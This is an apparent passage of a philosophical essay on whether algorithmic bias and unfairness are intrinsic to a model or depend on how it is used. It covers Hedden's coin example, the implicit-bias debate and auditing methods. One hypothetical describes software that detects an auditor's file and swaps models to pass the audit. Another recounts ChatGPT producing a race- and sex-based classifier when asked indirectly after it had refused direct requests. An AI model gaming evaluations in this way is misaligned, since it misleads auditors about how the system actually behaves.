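The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, give a similar definition and stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. For example, 7.8% of American aerospace engineers were women at the time, which clearly departs from women's share of the population. Whether it also departs from a moral norm depends on what caused it and on what a fair distribution of jobs would be.

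Their example of a self-driving car shows that bias can depend on the standard used to measure it. Suppose a company trains the car only in Pittsburgh, where it learns the local driving customs. The car may be unbiased relative to traffic in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to traffic across the United States. Two identical cars on the same street could therefore differ in bias solely because their makers intended one for Pittsburgh and the other for the whole country.

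Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, discuss software that predicts which students will succeed at university. They write that the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. Its purpose also matters, because a low prediction based on first-year grades could hurt minority students if the university used it to decide whom to admit, but help them if the university used it to decide who gets extra support.

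It would be a mistake to conclude that bias can never be intrinsic because it always involves a norm. Imagine a pocket calculator that adds 1 to every sum. We need the rules of arithmetic to call its answers wrong, but those rules are the same everywhere, and so are the wrong answers of every copy. Whether a departure from a norm is intrinsic depends on what else, besides the model's mapping, an auditor has to know in order to find it:

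| Norm | What else the auditor has to know | Can exact copies differ? |
|---|---|---|
| The same CV gets the same salary estimate, whatever the name | Nothing | No |
| Both groups have the same false positive rate | Who the people are and what happened to them | Yes |
| The car drives well wherever it is meant to be used | What the company intended | Yes |

The norm-theoretic account therefore allows for intrinsic bias, but only relative to some norms. It also explains why people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether a system is biased. They may be judging it by different norms, such as the first two in the table.

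Gabbrielle Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) describes two problems with the account. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" systematically departs from a norm, but we wouldn't normally call that a bias. Scientists also talk about useful biases that don't seem to break any genuine norm. Kelly answers the second problem by saying that these biases violate a *supposed* norm of treating like cases alike, which it can be right to break. For example, a donkey midway between two identical bales of hay has to prefer one of them or starve.

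*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) also raises a political objection. It argues that people who call an algorithm biased often demand that others fix it, stop using it or compensate its victims. Most accounts of bias assume some form of egalitarianism, which reasonable people may reject, so the paper concludes that it is wrong to press such demands on them. Whether or not auditors accept that conclusion, it gives them a practical reason to name the norm they are using. The measured disparity itself does not depend on whether someone accepts egalitarianism.

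### Bias as a way to fill gaps in the evidence

Johnson prefers to define bias without reference to norms. Evidence almost never settles a question by itself, so anything that learns from evidence needs assumptions to reach a conclusion from what it has observed. Johnson calls these assumptions biases. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above and uses shading to work out which shapes bulge outwards. The assumption is usually correct, and vision would work badly without it.

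On this functional account, the step from input to output determines which bias something is. Suppose three evaluators all infer that Mary is unsuited to a mathematics degree from the fact that she is a woman. One openly holds the sexist belief, one has an unconscious association, and one is a program trained on past students, most of whom were men. They have the same bias even though very different processes produce it.

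In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson shows how such a bias can arise without any explicit stereotype. A program has data on people's ages and whether they are good with computers, and it classifies each new person by a vote among the people closest in age. If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, the program will classify a new 70-year-old the same way, although nobody wrote a rule about old people.

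If "bias" means the assumptions a model uses to generalise, then it is intrinsic to every useful model. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning program without any assumptions could not generalise beyond the cases it had seen. But this sense of the word can't distinguish a fair hiring tool from an unfair one, since both rely on assumptions.

According to Johnson, harmful social biases also depend partly on surroundings. An admissions officer, Dr. R, might look only at test scores and never learn an applicant's sex. If Dr. R rejects more women because they score lower, and they score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Johnson says we could argue that Dr. R's method is biased against women. An exact double of Dr. R in a society where everyone could prepare equally well would follow the same method without that bias.

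### Bias as a disposition

If a model's bias is a disposition, like the fragility of glass, then an unchanged model can show a disparity in one audit and none in the next, because only some audits create the conditions that trigger the bias.

Something can also mask a disposition, as packaging keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Galvan and Payne (2024) recall in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* that the first version of ChatGPT refused to tell racist jokes. But when the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi asked it to write a program that predicted from race and sex whether someone would be a good scientist, the program classified only white men as good scientists. An auditor who had asked only direct questions would have missed this tendency.

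Masks are one reason we can't define a disposition simply as what a thing would do if tested. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* describes another, which is that a thing can gain or lose a disposition at the moment of the test. Software could behave similarly. Suppose a vendor's product detects the auditor's file and switches to a different model to process it. The product would pass any audit that used the file, but the model that serves the public would still treat the groups unequally.

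Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions are always intrinsic. Lewis thought so, as did Mark Johnston and George Molnar, according to Seungbae Park, who agrees. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are extrinsic. For example, a key has the power to open a certain door, but it loses that power if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed. Her opponents can reply that the key still has the power to open locks of a certain shape, and that any exact copy of it has that power too.

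Both descriptions can be true of a model, and they support different predictions. Suppose a speech recogniser often mistranscribes a vowel that is common in Glasgow. Every copy is disposed to mistranscribe that vowel. The recogniser is also disposed to mistranscribe people from Glasgow, but it would lose that disposition if Glaswegians began to pronounce the vowel differently. The soap dispenser's fault is tied much more closely to the group it affects, because dark skin reflects less light everywhere. How far a bias persists when a model is used in a new place therefore depends on how closely the feature the model responds to is tied to the group.

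Lewis also discusses paired dispositions, in which two things are disposed to respond to each other and produce the response together. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, and water is disposed to dissolve sugar. Similarly, the rent model is disposed to produce a gap when it scores a population like the first city's, and that population is disposed to produce a gap when such a model scores it. People usually attribute the gap to the model alone, perhaps because the model is easier to change than the population.

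### Does every model have such a disposition?

A critic could say this makes the claim of bias trivial. The artificial file of tenants showed that even an ordinary model will produce a huge gap on some set of people. If a bias is just a disposition to produce a gap under some condition, almost every model is biased against almost every group.

Everything breaks if we hit it hard enough, but "fragile" is still an informative word because a fragile thing breaks under less force than most things can withstand. Bias can be understood in the same way. Suppose that one hiring model suggests lower salaries for women's CVs under 95 of 100 ordinary prompts, and another does so under 3 of the same 100. Both are disposed to do this under some conditions, but an employer is likely to encounter it only with the first. A useful claim of bias therefore specifies the range of conditions that produce the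 gap, the size of the gap and how other models behave under the same conditions.

The auditor also has to state the conditions before looking at the results. If someone says that a model is biased "under the right conditions" and then counts only the conditions that produced a gap as the right ones, no result could refute the claim. Philosophers ran into a similar problem when they tried to define dispositions by what happens under ideal conditions. *Unfinkable dispositions* proposes that conditions are ideal when nothing outside the object interferes and the actual laws of nature hold, but concedes that this isn't a satisfying analysis. Requiring that nothing interferes doesn't help an auditor, because a language model can't answer without a prompt and every prompt influences the answer.

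In *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson (2026) draws the more radical conclusion from this that evaluation helps create what it measures. On this view, a language model has no answer until it is prompted, and each prompt selects one of many possible answers. Johnson's evidence includes Google's PaLM model giving different answers when asked how important religion was in its life and when asked how unimportant it was.

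Such results are a good reason to doubt that a model has a single degree of bias independent of the prompt. Something about its bias may still be fixed in advance, because the model's parameters and the prompt together determine how probable each answer is, and an exact copy would assign the same probabilities. A model's disposition to answer differently when the question changes may be intrinsic even though no single number describes it.

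### Does implicit bias belong to people or to places?

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Tests of implicit bias use timed tasks to measure how readily someone associates a social group with, for example, good or bad words. Researchers long treated the scores as measures of individual attitudes. In 2017, however, Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg argued that the scores reflect situations more than individuals, a theory they called the bias of crowds.

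Their main evidence is that average scores for places are stable, while individuals' scores are not. When students on 18 American campuses took the test twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.25 for individual students but 0.72 for campus averages. Galvan and Payne add that individual scores predict discriminatory behaviour only weakly, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.24, whereas regional averages are much more strongly associated with outcomes such as racial disparities in health and police shootings.

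Connor and Evers (2020) replied in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that implicit bias is probably a property of individuals that the tests measure badly. Random errors cancel out in an average, so if people with more bias happen to cluster in some places, the averages for places will look stable even if nothing about a place affects anyone's score.

An invented calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that 2% of the variation in scores comes from differences between campuses, 23% from lasting differences between students on the same campus, and 75% from noise. The correlation between a student's two scores is then 0.02 + 0.23 = 0.25. If 100 students take the test on each campus, averaging divides the last two parts by 100, and the correlation between a campus's two averages is

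(2 + 0.23) / (2 + 0.23 + 0.75) = 0.75.

Very small differences between campuses are therefore enough to produce correlations like those in the study, but there do have to be some. When Payne and colleagues randomly reassigned the students to campuses in a simulation, the correlation between campus averages fell to about the level for individuals.

In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (2021), Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg say they agree with most of this. They never meant that situations account for more of the variation than people do, only that differences between situations are more reliable and predict more. They argue that an average can tell us about a place even if what it averages occurs in individuals. Fear occurs in individuals, but if most people leave a film frightened, we can reasonably call the film scary.

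The two sides still disagree about why campuses differ. In a simulation, Connor and Evers removed students with very high scores from the most biased campuses and students with very low scores from the least biased ones. The campus averages became less stable, and they concluded that the stability had come from individuals. Payne and colleagues answer that the campus may cause a student's high score, for example if the student walks past a Confederate monument every day. The simulation can't distinguish these explanations, because removing a student also removes the monument's influence on that student.

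Unstable individual scores are also weak evidence that people have no lasting biases. In *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias can be Measured Reliably*, Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai propose giving each person the same test several times. If two scores from the same person correlate at r and their errors are independent, the averages of k tests correlate at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.25 and eight tests, that is 0.73, about the same as for the campuses. Averaging many tests of one person reveals what is stable about that person, just as averaging over many people in one place reveals what is stable about the place. The most sensible summary of the debate may be the title of another paper, *Implicit Bias Reflects the Personal and the Social*.

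Galvan and Payne compare human bias with that of chatbots. They observe that when a chatbot says something racist, people readily blame the text it learned from, but when a person does so, they blame the person's character. The comparison helps us think about causes, but it doesn't make the chatbot's bias extrinsic. What a model learned from its training text is stored in its parameters, so every copy has it wherever it is used. According to the bias-of-crowds theory, by contrast, a person's surroundings keep prompting the associations, so someone who moved elsewhere might soon have a different score. Those surroundings are more like a language model's prompt, such as the earlier sentence whose pronoun the models tended to repeat.

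Models are also easier to test than people. Anyone with access to a model can run a copy of it on other people's records or with other prompts to see whether the bias persists, but nobody can put an exact copy of a student on another campus.

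## Is unfairness a fact about the algorithm or about its use?

If an auditor proved that every copy of a model gives two groups different results, whatever the prompt and whoever the people are, that would show the disparity lies in the model, but not that it is unfair. A program that recommends people for breast cancer screening will pick far more women than men in any city, and few people would object. A system with no measured disparity can also be used unfairly. For example, a college could buy software that predicts which students will drop out and shows no gap between groups on any measure, then offer free tutoring to flagged students from one group and advise flagged students from the other to leave.

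Many philosophers separate a prediction from the decision someone bases on it. According to *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, predictions are meant to be accurate and decisions are meant to allocate some good. A prediction can therefore go wrong by containing systematic errors about one group, and a decision can go wrong by distributing a benefit unjustly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of COMPAS, whose extra false positives for Black defendants seem unfair if a high score leads to jail, but not if it leads to helpful services.

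Philosophers disagree about whether a prediction can be unfair apart from its use, and whether statistics could reveal it.

### People, coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues that an algorithm can fail almost every statistical test of fairness and still be perfectly fair. Hedden asks whether an algorithm is unfair to people because of their group. Algorithms don't have motives, so "because" here means that group membership causes or explains the treatment.

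In the argument's imaginary case, everyone gets a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm gives each person the number on their coin's label as a score, and predicts that the coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5.

It is hard to see how this algorithm could be unfair to anyone because of their room. It uses only the label, which is clearly the relevant fact and has nothing to do with the room. No other method can be expected to make fewer mistakes.

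Now put 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels predict, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Other measures are not:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
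| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Hedden collected eleven statistical criteria of fairness from the literature, and this algorithm meets only one of them, calibration. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads close to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict than most coins in room A. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some criteria must conflict when base rates differ. Hedden's example shows that even with equal base rates, the best predictor can fail nearly all the criteria.

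If a fair algorithm can fail a criterion, then fairness doesn't require meeting it. An auditor who finds unequal false positive rates has therefore not yet shown that the algorithm is unfair. One possible counterexample is enough for this conclusion, so it doesn't matter that chance would almost never sort people this neatly. (If each room must hold 20 of these 40 people, the odds of this exact split are about one in 138 billion.)

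Hedden argues that the algorithm would still be fair if something depended on its predictions. We could add prizes and penalties, and still nobody would be treated differently because of their room. Hedden also doubts that only actions can be unfair. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a private club when a woman took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. There seems to be something wrong with forming that belief about someone because of their race, even without acting on it.

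### What the coins leave open

Hedden's argument doesn't show that COMPAS or any other real algorithm is fair. Unlike the rooms, which have no history, race and sex influence both what people do and what their records say about them. Hedden accepts this, and also that failing one of the ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness. A gap might arise, for example, because an algorithm relies on a stand-in for race. How strong the evidence is depends on the base rates and on how many people in each group are hard to predict.

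Hedden thinks calibration may be necessary for fairness but probably isn't sufficient, since fairness might also require an algorithm to ignore group membership. These two requirements can conflict. Suppose an algorithm predicts flips of unlabeled coins, and everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. The algorithm can then be calibrated only if it uses the room. Hedden would give up the rule against using group membership, but others might give up calibration, especially if they accept Hu's argument that no imperfect score is calibrated for every group.

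Hedden at one point calls an algorithm of this kind "intrinsically fair", but its fairness would not pass the duplicate test. If a copy of the label-reading algorithm were used in another building, where someone had put false labels on room B's coins, it would follow the same rule, but its scores would not be calibrated for room B. Even calibration, the one criterion that survives Hedden's argument, therefore depends on the algorithm's surroundings.

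### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that the example leaves out an important fact, which is that most real predictions about a person rely on what similar people did. We can find a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so the makers of a risk score have to look at what similar defendants did.

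Viganò and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ways of pricing car insurance. One model sets a driver's premium using only that driver's record. The other also uses the records of people of the same age and sex. A careful driver might reasonably complain about the second model, because it isn't the driver's fault that others of that age drive badly. They connect this complaint to the principle, defended by several philosophers, that we should treat people as individuals. Other considerations can outweigh this principle. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about other patients if that improves the chance of saving someone's life.

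On this view, predictions based on other people's data need a justification, and their benefits may supply one. But the benefits might be enough only if the harm from mistakes is also proportionate across groups, which could require equal error rates. Equal error rates could then be necessary for these predictions to be fair, even though they aren't in the coin case. Hertweck (2023), in a summary also called *People are not coins*, says that the authors don't dispute that Hedden's argument is correct, but do dispute that it is relevant to most machine learning.

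They are right that a counterexample about one kind of prediction doesn't settle what another kind requires. But they don't show that equal error rates are necessary for predictions about people. They say only that some such criterion might be, and they don't define "proportionate". The principle of treating people as individuals doesn't supply the missing argument, because using a risk score means judging everyone by other people's behaviour. If that wrongs a Black defendant, it wrongs a white defendant in the same way, and equalising the error rates wouldn't make either judgement more individual.

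The two kinds of data are also harder to separate than they look. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that even evidence about one individual depends on generalisations. When an insurer treats a driver's two past accidents as a sign of risk, it assumes that past accidents predict future ones, and the evidence for that comes mostly from other drivers. Viganò and colleagues reply that someone could in principle learn about a person from their history alone, as with the coin. That is possible for a habit such as arriving late, but hardly for an event that happens to most people once or never.

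### Caring equally about mistakes

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, instead attribute unfairness to the person who acts on the algorithm's output. They argue that fairness depends on whether that person cares equally about people from different groups, not on the outcomes those groups get. On their view, unequal concern shows up as different decision thresholds for different groups.

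A short calculation shows the connection. Suppose a judge thinks that wrongly jailing someone has a cost of a and wrongly releasing someone has a cost of b. If a defendant's risk of reoffending is r, the expected cost is (1 − r)a for jail and rb for release. Jail has the lower expected cost when

r > a/(a + b).

A judge who thinks wrongly jailing a defendant is as bad as wrongly releasing one will jail anyone with a risk above 0.5. If the judge thinks wrongly jailing a white defendant is four times as bad as wrongly releasing one, the threshold for white defendants rises to 0.8. If the threshold for Black defendants is still 0.5, a Black defendant with a risk of 0.6 goes to jail and a white defendant with the same risk goes home. The scores could be perfectly accurate, because the unfairness comes from the judge weighing the two mistakes differently for white and Black defendants.

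An auditor can't observe how much a judge cares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. The coin example shows why this evidence is only initial. The threshold is 0.5 in both rooms, but the algorithm makes three false positives for every false negative in room A and equal numbers of each in room B. An auditor who relied on the ratio would wrongly suspect someone of caring less about room A. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman also considers the ratio suggestive at most, and points out that it depends partly on base rates.

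Even openly different thresholds don't prove unequal concern. Long argues that when a mistake harms one group more than another, their thresholds should reflect that. If a week in jail does twice as much harm to people who would lose their jobs, a judge who cares equally about everyone would use a threshold of 2/3 for them and 1/2 for others.

On this account, whoever sets the threshold is responsible for the unfairness. That is often the user, but a vendor who sells a program with a fixed threshold has also decided how to weigh false positives against false negatives, whether or not anyone at the company thought about it.

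### Models that could do better

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that models themselves can be unjust, apart from any decision made with them. They reject both the view that developers should care only about performance and leave social costs to policymakers, and the view that we should forget about fair algorithms and build a just society instead. They hold that a model is just only if no one could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones.

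Hedden's algorithm doesn't violate the principle, because no one could improve its predictions for room B, the people there are not disadvantaged, and nothing is at stake. Lazar and Stone call the difference between the rooms an innocent statistical artefact. They add that the example starts to look less fair if people play repeatedly for real benefits, and even less fair if one group already suffers from injustice.

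A small change to the coins shows what their principle adds. Suppose the label-maker inspected the coins carefully in room A but less carefully in room B. In room B, half of the coins labelled 0.6 always land heads, and the other half have a 20% chance of landing heads. Half of the coins labelled 0.4 have an 80% chance, and the other half never land heads. The labels are correct on average, so the scores are still calibrated and every figure in the table stays the same. But with accurate labels, the algorithm would make 2 mistakes in room B instead of 8, and the false positive rate there would fall from 40% to 10%.

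An auditor who saw only the predictions and results couldn't tell the careless label-maker from the careful one, so statistics based on these alone can't show whether a gap is unfair. The auditor has to find out whether someone could have done better for room B. Yang and colleagues did something similar for chest X-rays by comparing training methods.

Real records can resemble the careless labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Grant's argument that people from poor neighbourhoods who would repay a loan often have trouble showing it, because their records look like those of neighbours who wouldn't. If a lender can collect better information about them, such as a history of paying rent on time, the principle gives the lender a reason to do so.

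Lazar and Stone think an avoidable gap is worse if its cause is unjust. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works less well for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. They also think it is worse for a powerful organisation to endorse such a model than for a small contractor.

The principle leaves open two difficult questions: how large a loss for the advantaged group would be disproportionate, and what counts as performance. The better rent model made fewer mistakes about group B but had a higher false positive rate, so whether it performed better for the group depends on how much each kind of mistake harms a tenant.

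Injustice in this sense applies to the model rather than the decision, but it is not intrinsic to the model because it depends on which groups are disadvantaged and on what other models are possible. A model could become unjust without changing if a society began to mistreat one of the groups it scores.

### Is the algorithm the wrong thing to assess?

Other critics think we learn little about fairness by examining an algorithm on its own. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz write that the discrimination people attribute to COMPAS arises only when judges act on the scores, and is not "an inherent feature of the model itself". Pfohl and colleagues likewise call fairness "not an inherent property of a model".

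Computer scientists usually manage complicated systems through abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring whatever surrounds it. According to Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), this is part of the appeal of fairness research, because setting aside the court or company that uses an algorithm leaves a neat technical problem. Selbst and colleagues named this the framing trap in 2019. Buyl and De Bie describe the related limitation that a method for making an algorithm fair in one setting often doesn't work in another.

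Narayanan asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they hadn't committed yet, often using a score that defendants can't easily understand or challenge. Whether that is just doesn't depend on how the two groups compare. In a study Narayanan cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents thought jail was so harmful that, by the researchers' estimate, no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify jailing them. If that is right, equal error rates would distribute the harm more evenly but wouldn't justify it.

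Narayanan gives the example of Retorio, a hiring program that assesses job applicants from videos. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a video, the applicant's score went up a lot. Such a program could still pass a bias audit, because glasses and bookshelves may be equally common in both groups the audit compares. Applicants would still have good reason to complain that it doesn't measure their ability to do the job. Employers also tend to use these tools to hire shop and call-centre workers but not the engineers who build them, an inequality that an audit of one system can't detect.

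The best evidence that fairness depends on use comes from Kentucky, where introducing a risk assessment helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Stevenson found that this happened because leniency increased more among judges in mostly white rural counties than among judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for white and Black defendants. As a hypothetical example, judges in a rural county with 90 white and 10 Black defendants raise their release rate by 20 percentage points, and judges in a city with 50 of each raise it by 5. Across both places, the release rate rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants. An audit of the score alone would not have predicted such a gap, because it comes from differences in how judges respond to the score.

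Narayanan concludes that treating fairness as a statistical property of algorithms is "effectively a category error", meaning that it applies the idea to the wrong kind of thing. Fairness should be assessed across the whole decision-making system, including the organisation that uses the algorithm and the people being judged.

These cases show that an algorithm's error rates are a poor guide to what happens to people. They don't show that it is meaningless to call an algorithm unfair. A salary model that suggests lower pay for the same CV under a woman's name gives employers the wrong figure before anyone has decided anything. An employer could correct for the difference or ignore the model, but the fault would still be in the model.

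### Who is responsible?

If only the use of an algorithm can be unfair, developers might seem to have no responsibility. A vendor could point to the judges who make the decisions, and a judge could point to the vendor's score. This worry is realistic, since Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring that a human always make the final decision.

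Narayanan also accepts that a few cases fit the idea of a discriminatory algorithm reasonably well. Amazon abandoned a program for screening CVs after finding that it was biased by gender. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements. A British police force changed its Harm Assessment Risk Tool because of concern that it singled out people from poorer areas. Each organisation dealt with a problem by changing or withdrawing an algorithm, which would make little sense if the algorithm were never the source of the problem.

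The cases are limited evidence, though. Amazon scrapped its program instead of repairing it, and Narayanan points readers to a later outside evaluation of Facebook's changes. Amazon and Facebook also ran the systems they had built, so neither could blame a separate user. Narayanan thinks none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny or the threat of legal action.

Developers can be responsible for unfairness that isn't intrinsic to their products. A toy with small parts is safe for a ten-year-old but dangerous for a baby, so the danger depends partly on who uses it. A company that sells the toy for babies is still to blame, because it knew who would use it and could have made a different one. Developers of algorithms are in a similar position when they can foresee how customers will use a product and can change it or refuse to sell it.

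Some choices belong almost entirely to the developer. In the hospital case, the developer chose to predict cost instead of illness, and a hospital that received only the scores could not have corrected for this. Narayanan warns that technical staff often make such choices by default, although in public services they have no authority to decide what a policy is for. An official who leaves these choices to them therefore shares responsibility for the result.

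Lazar and Stone think those who design and deploy models are responsible for how well the models predict for disadvantaged groups, while people with the proper authority should decide how to use the predictions. They worry that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society would bypass the democratic process. They recommend testing a model at a range of reasonable thresholds, so the developer can assess it without deciding in advance which threshold a court should use.

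Hedden also distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from what people should do about its effects. A city that charges people for driving at busy times may burden poorer drivers, but it can cut their taxes instead of abandoning the charge. Similarly, a government might keep an accurate risk score and change how courts respond to it. But a private company that sells risk scores can't change the tax system or tell a judge what to do. If nobody else will prevent the harm, Hedden thinks there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm. Hedden leaves open how much discretion private companies have, and suggests that public bodies may have stricter duties to reduce inequality.

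Organisations that use an algorithm have duties its developer cannot carry out for them, such as giving people a way to challenge a decision. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. According to Narayanan, such systems have often relied on flawed data and given people no chance to appeal. Even if a developer had equalised the error rates between groups, a falsely accused family would still have had no way to challenge the accusation.

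## How can an auditor find out how far a finding extends?

Developers and users of a system can respond better to a disparity if they know where else it will appear. An auditor cannot test the system at every college, with every prompt and in every future year, but can learn a good deal from the data already collected, and more from a few well-chosen extra tests.

### Rerunning the audit under other choices

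In a multiverse analysis, an auditor lists defensible choices for an audit, repeats the audit under every combination of them, and reports all the results. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, after many published findings in their field had failed to replicate. If there are two reasonable ways to group people, two ways to treat small groups and seven possible test populations, the auditor runs 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 audits.

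In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) audited 61,440 models that predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They audited each model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They compared either white people with everyone else or each racial category separately, and used either all the test data or a subset, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. They measured disparity as the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

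For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. The researchers picked out one model because its scores varied by a typical amount. It scored 0.638 on the full test data with every racial category separate, and a perfect 0 under another evaluation. A company could therefore make a model look fair by choosing the evaluation after seeing the scores. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking".

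Part of this spread is probably noise, which inflates the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of many small groups. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01% of the data, so a test on a single city might include only one or two of its members. Merging everyone who isn't white into one group removes this noise, but it can hide a disparity, as pooling did with the job applicants. The researchers included the option of leaving small groups out because it is common practice, but they strongly discourage it.

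If a gap keeps the same direction in all 28 audits, none of the listed choices is responsible for it, but an unlisted choice could be. The share of audits that show a gap is not a probability, because an auditor could change it by adding ten nearly identical subsets. The auditor should therefore settle the list before looking at the results.

### Comparing people with matched characteristics

A reweighted evaluation estimates how much of a gap would remain if the groups had the same mix of some characteristic v. For group A, the remaining gap is

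T = e_A − Σ e(v) × Pr(v | A),

where e_A is the group's error rate, e(v) is the error rate of the comparison group among people with characteristic v, and Pr(v | A) is the share of group A with that characteristic.

Suppose a call centre's speech recogniser makes more mistakes with rural callers, who more often have noisy phone lines:

| | Rural callers | Urban callers |
|---|---|---|
| Share on noisy lines | 80% | 20% |
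| Words wrong on noisy lines | 33% | 30% |
| Words wrong on clear lines | 13% | 10% |
| Words wrong overall | 29% | 14% |

The overall gap is 15 points. If urban callers had the same lines as rural ones, the recogniser would get 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26% of their words wrong. Line quality therefore accounts for 12 points of the gap, and 3 remain.

Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of with another group. They weight each person in the population by the probability that someone with the same characteristic belongs to the group. With equal numbers of rural and urban callers, this would leave a gap of only about 1 point, because most of the people on noisy lines in the comparison would be rural.

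An auditor can use the same arithmetic to forecast the gap in a new population. If the phone company's repairs left only 30% of rural callers on noisy lines, the recogniser would get 0.3 × 33 + 0.7 × 13 = 19% of rural callers' words wrong, and the gap would shrink to 5 points. The forecast assumes that the error rates on each kind of line stay the same and that the audit included every kind of caller in the new population.

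Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 1,000 urban callers, the 200 on noisy lines would carry 80% of the weight. By the usual approximation, the weighted figure would be about as precise as an unweighted one from 308 callers.

The auditor still has to decide which characteristics to match. A gap that matching removes may still come from a flaw in the recogniser, as in the earlier accent example. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing the characteristics based on what is known about the causes of the differences, and reporting the matched comparison alongside the unmatched one.

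### Bounding the gap in nearby populations

An auditor who has no idea how the population will change can't forecast the gap, but can calculate the largest gap possible in any population within a stated distance of the audit data. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance for this. Roughly, this distance measures how much we would have to change the entries in one data set, such as students' school marks, to turn it into another.

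In the simplest version, every record can move by up to a distance δ, so the decision can change only for people within δ of the line between being flagged and not being flagged. The largest possible gap is the measured gap, plus the share of the worse-treated group who were not flagged but are within δ of the line, plus the share of the other group who were flagged but are within δ of the line.

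Among students who stayed at the college, the software flagged 36% of the first-generation group and 20% of the rest. Suppose that a small change in marks could flag up to another 5% of the first-generation students and clear up to 4% of the others. The largest gap would then be 41 − 16 = 25 points. If changes in the other direction could clear up to 6% of the first-generation students and flag up to another 3% of the others, the smallest gap would be 30 − 23 = 7 points. In any population this close to the audit data, the software would therefore still flag first-generation students more often, by between 7 and 25 points.

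Other versions limit the average movement, so some records can move further if others stay put. The calculation then changes the decisions that widen the gap most per unit of movement. Changing one decision affects a small group's rate more than a large group's, so it is harder to certify that a system treats small groups equally. Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method on home-equity loan data, training 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 applicants each. The worst-case figure from the sample was usually larger than the gap in the full data, as their theory predicts.

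The method treats recorded outcomes and group membership as correct and keeps both fixed, so every population it covers has the same base rates. The two cities that bought the same rent model had different base rates, so no bound calculated from city 1's data would cover city 2, however large a distance the auditor chose.

Taturyan and colleagues' guarantee instead covers changes in the groups' sizes. For example, if a group's share of the population can vary only between 40% and 60%, the overall rate at which the system flags people can change by at most a fifth of the gap between the groups' rates. Neither method shows how much change to expect, but an auditor could estimate it from how much the data changed in past years.

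### Separating the model from the setting

In a crossed design, the auditor tests every model in every setting. Each measured gap then has four parts:

gap = overall average + model effect + setting effect + interaction.

The interaction is whatever is specific to one model in one setting. In this invented example, three hiring models each face three prompts, and the figures are the percentage points by which the model invites men more often than women:

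| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Model C | 2 | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

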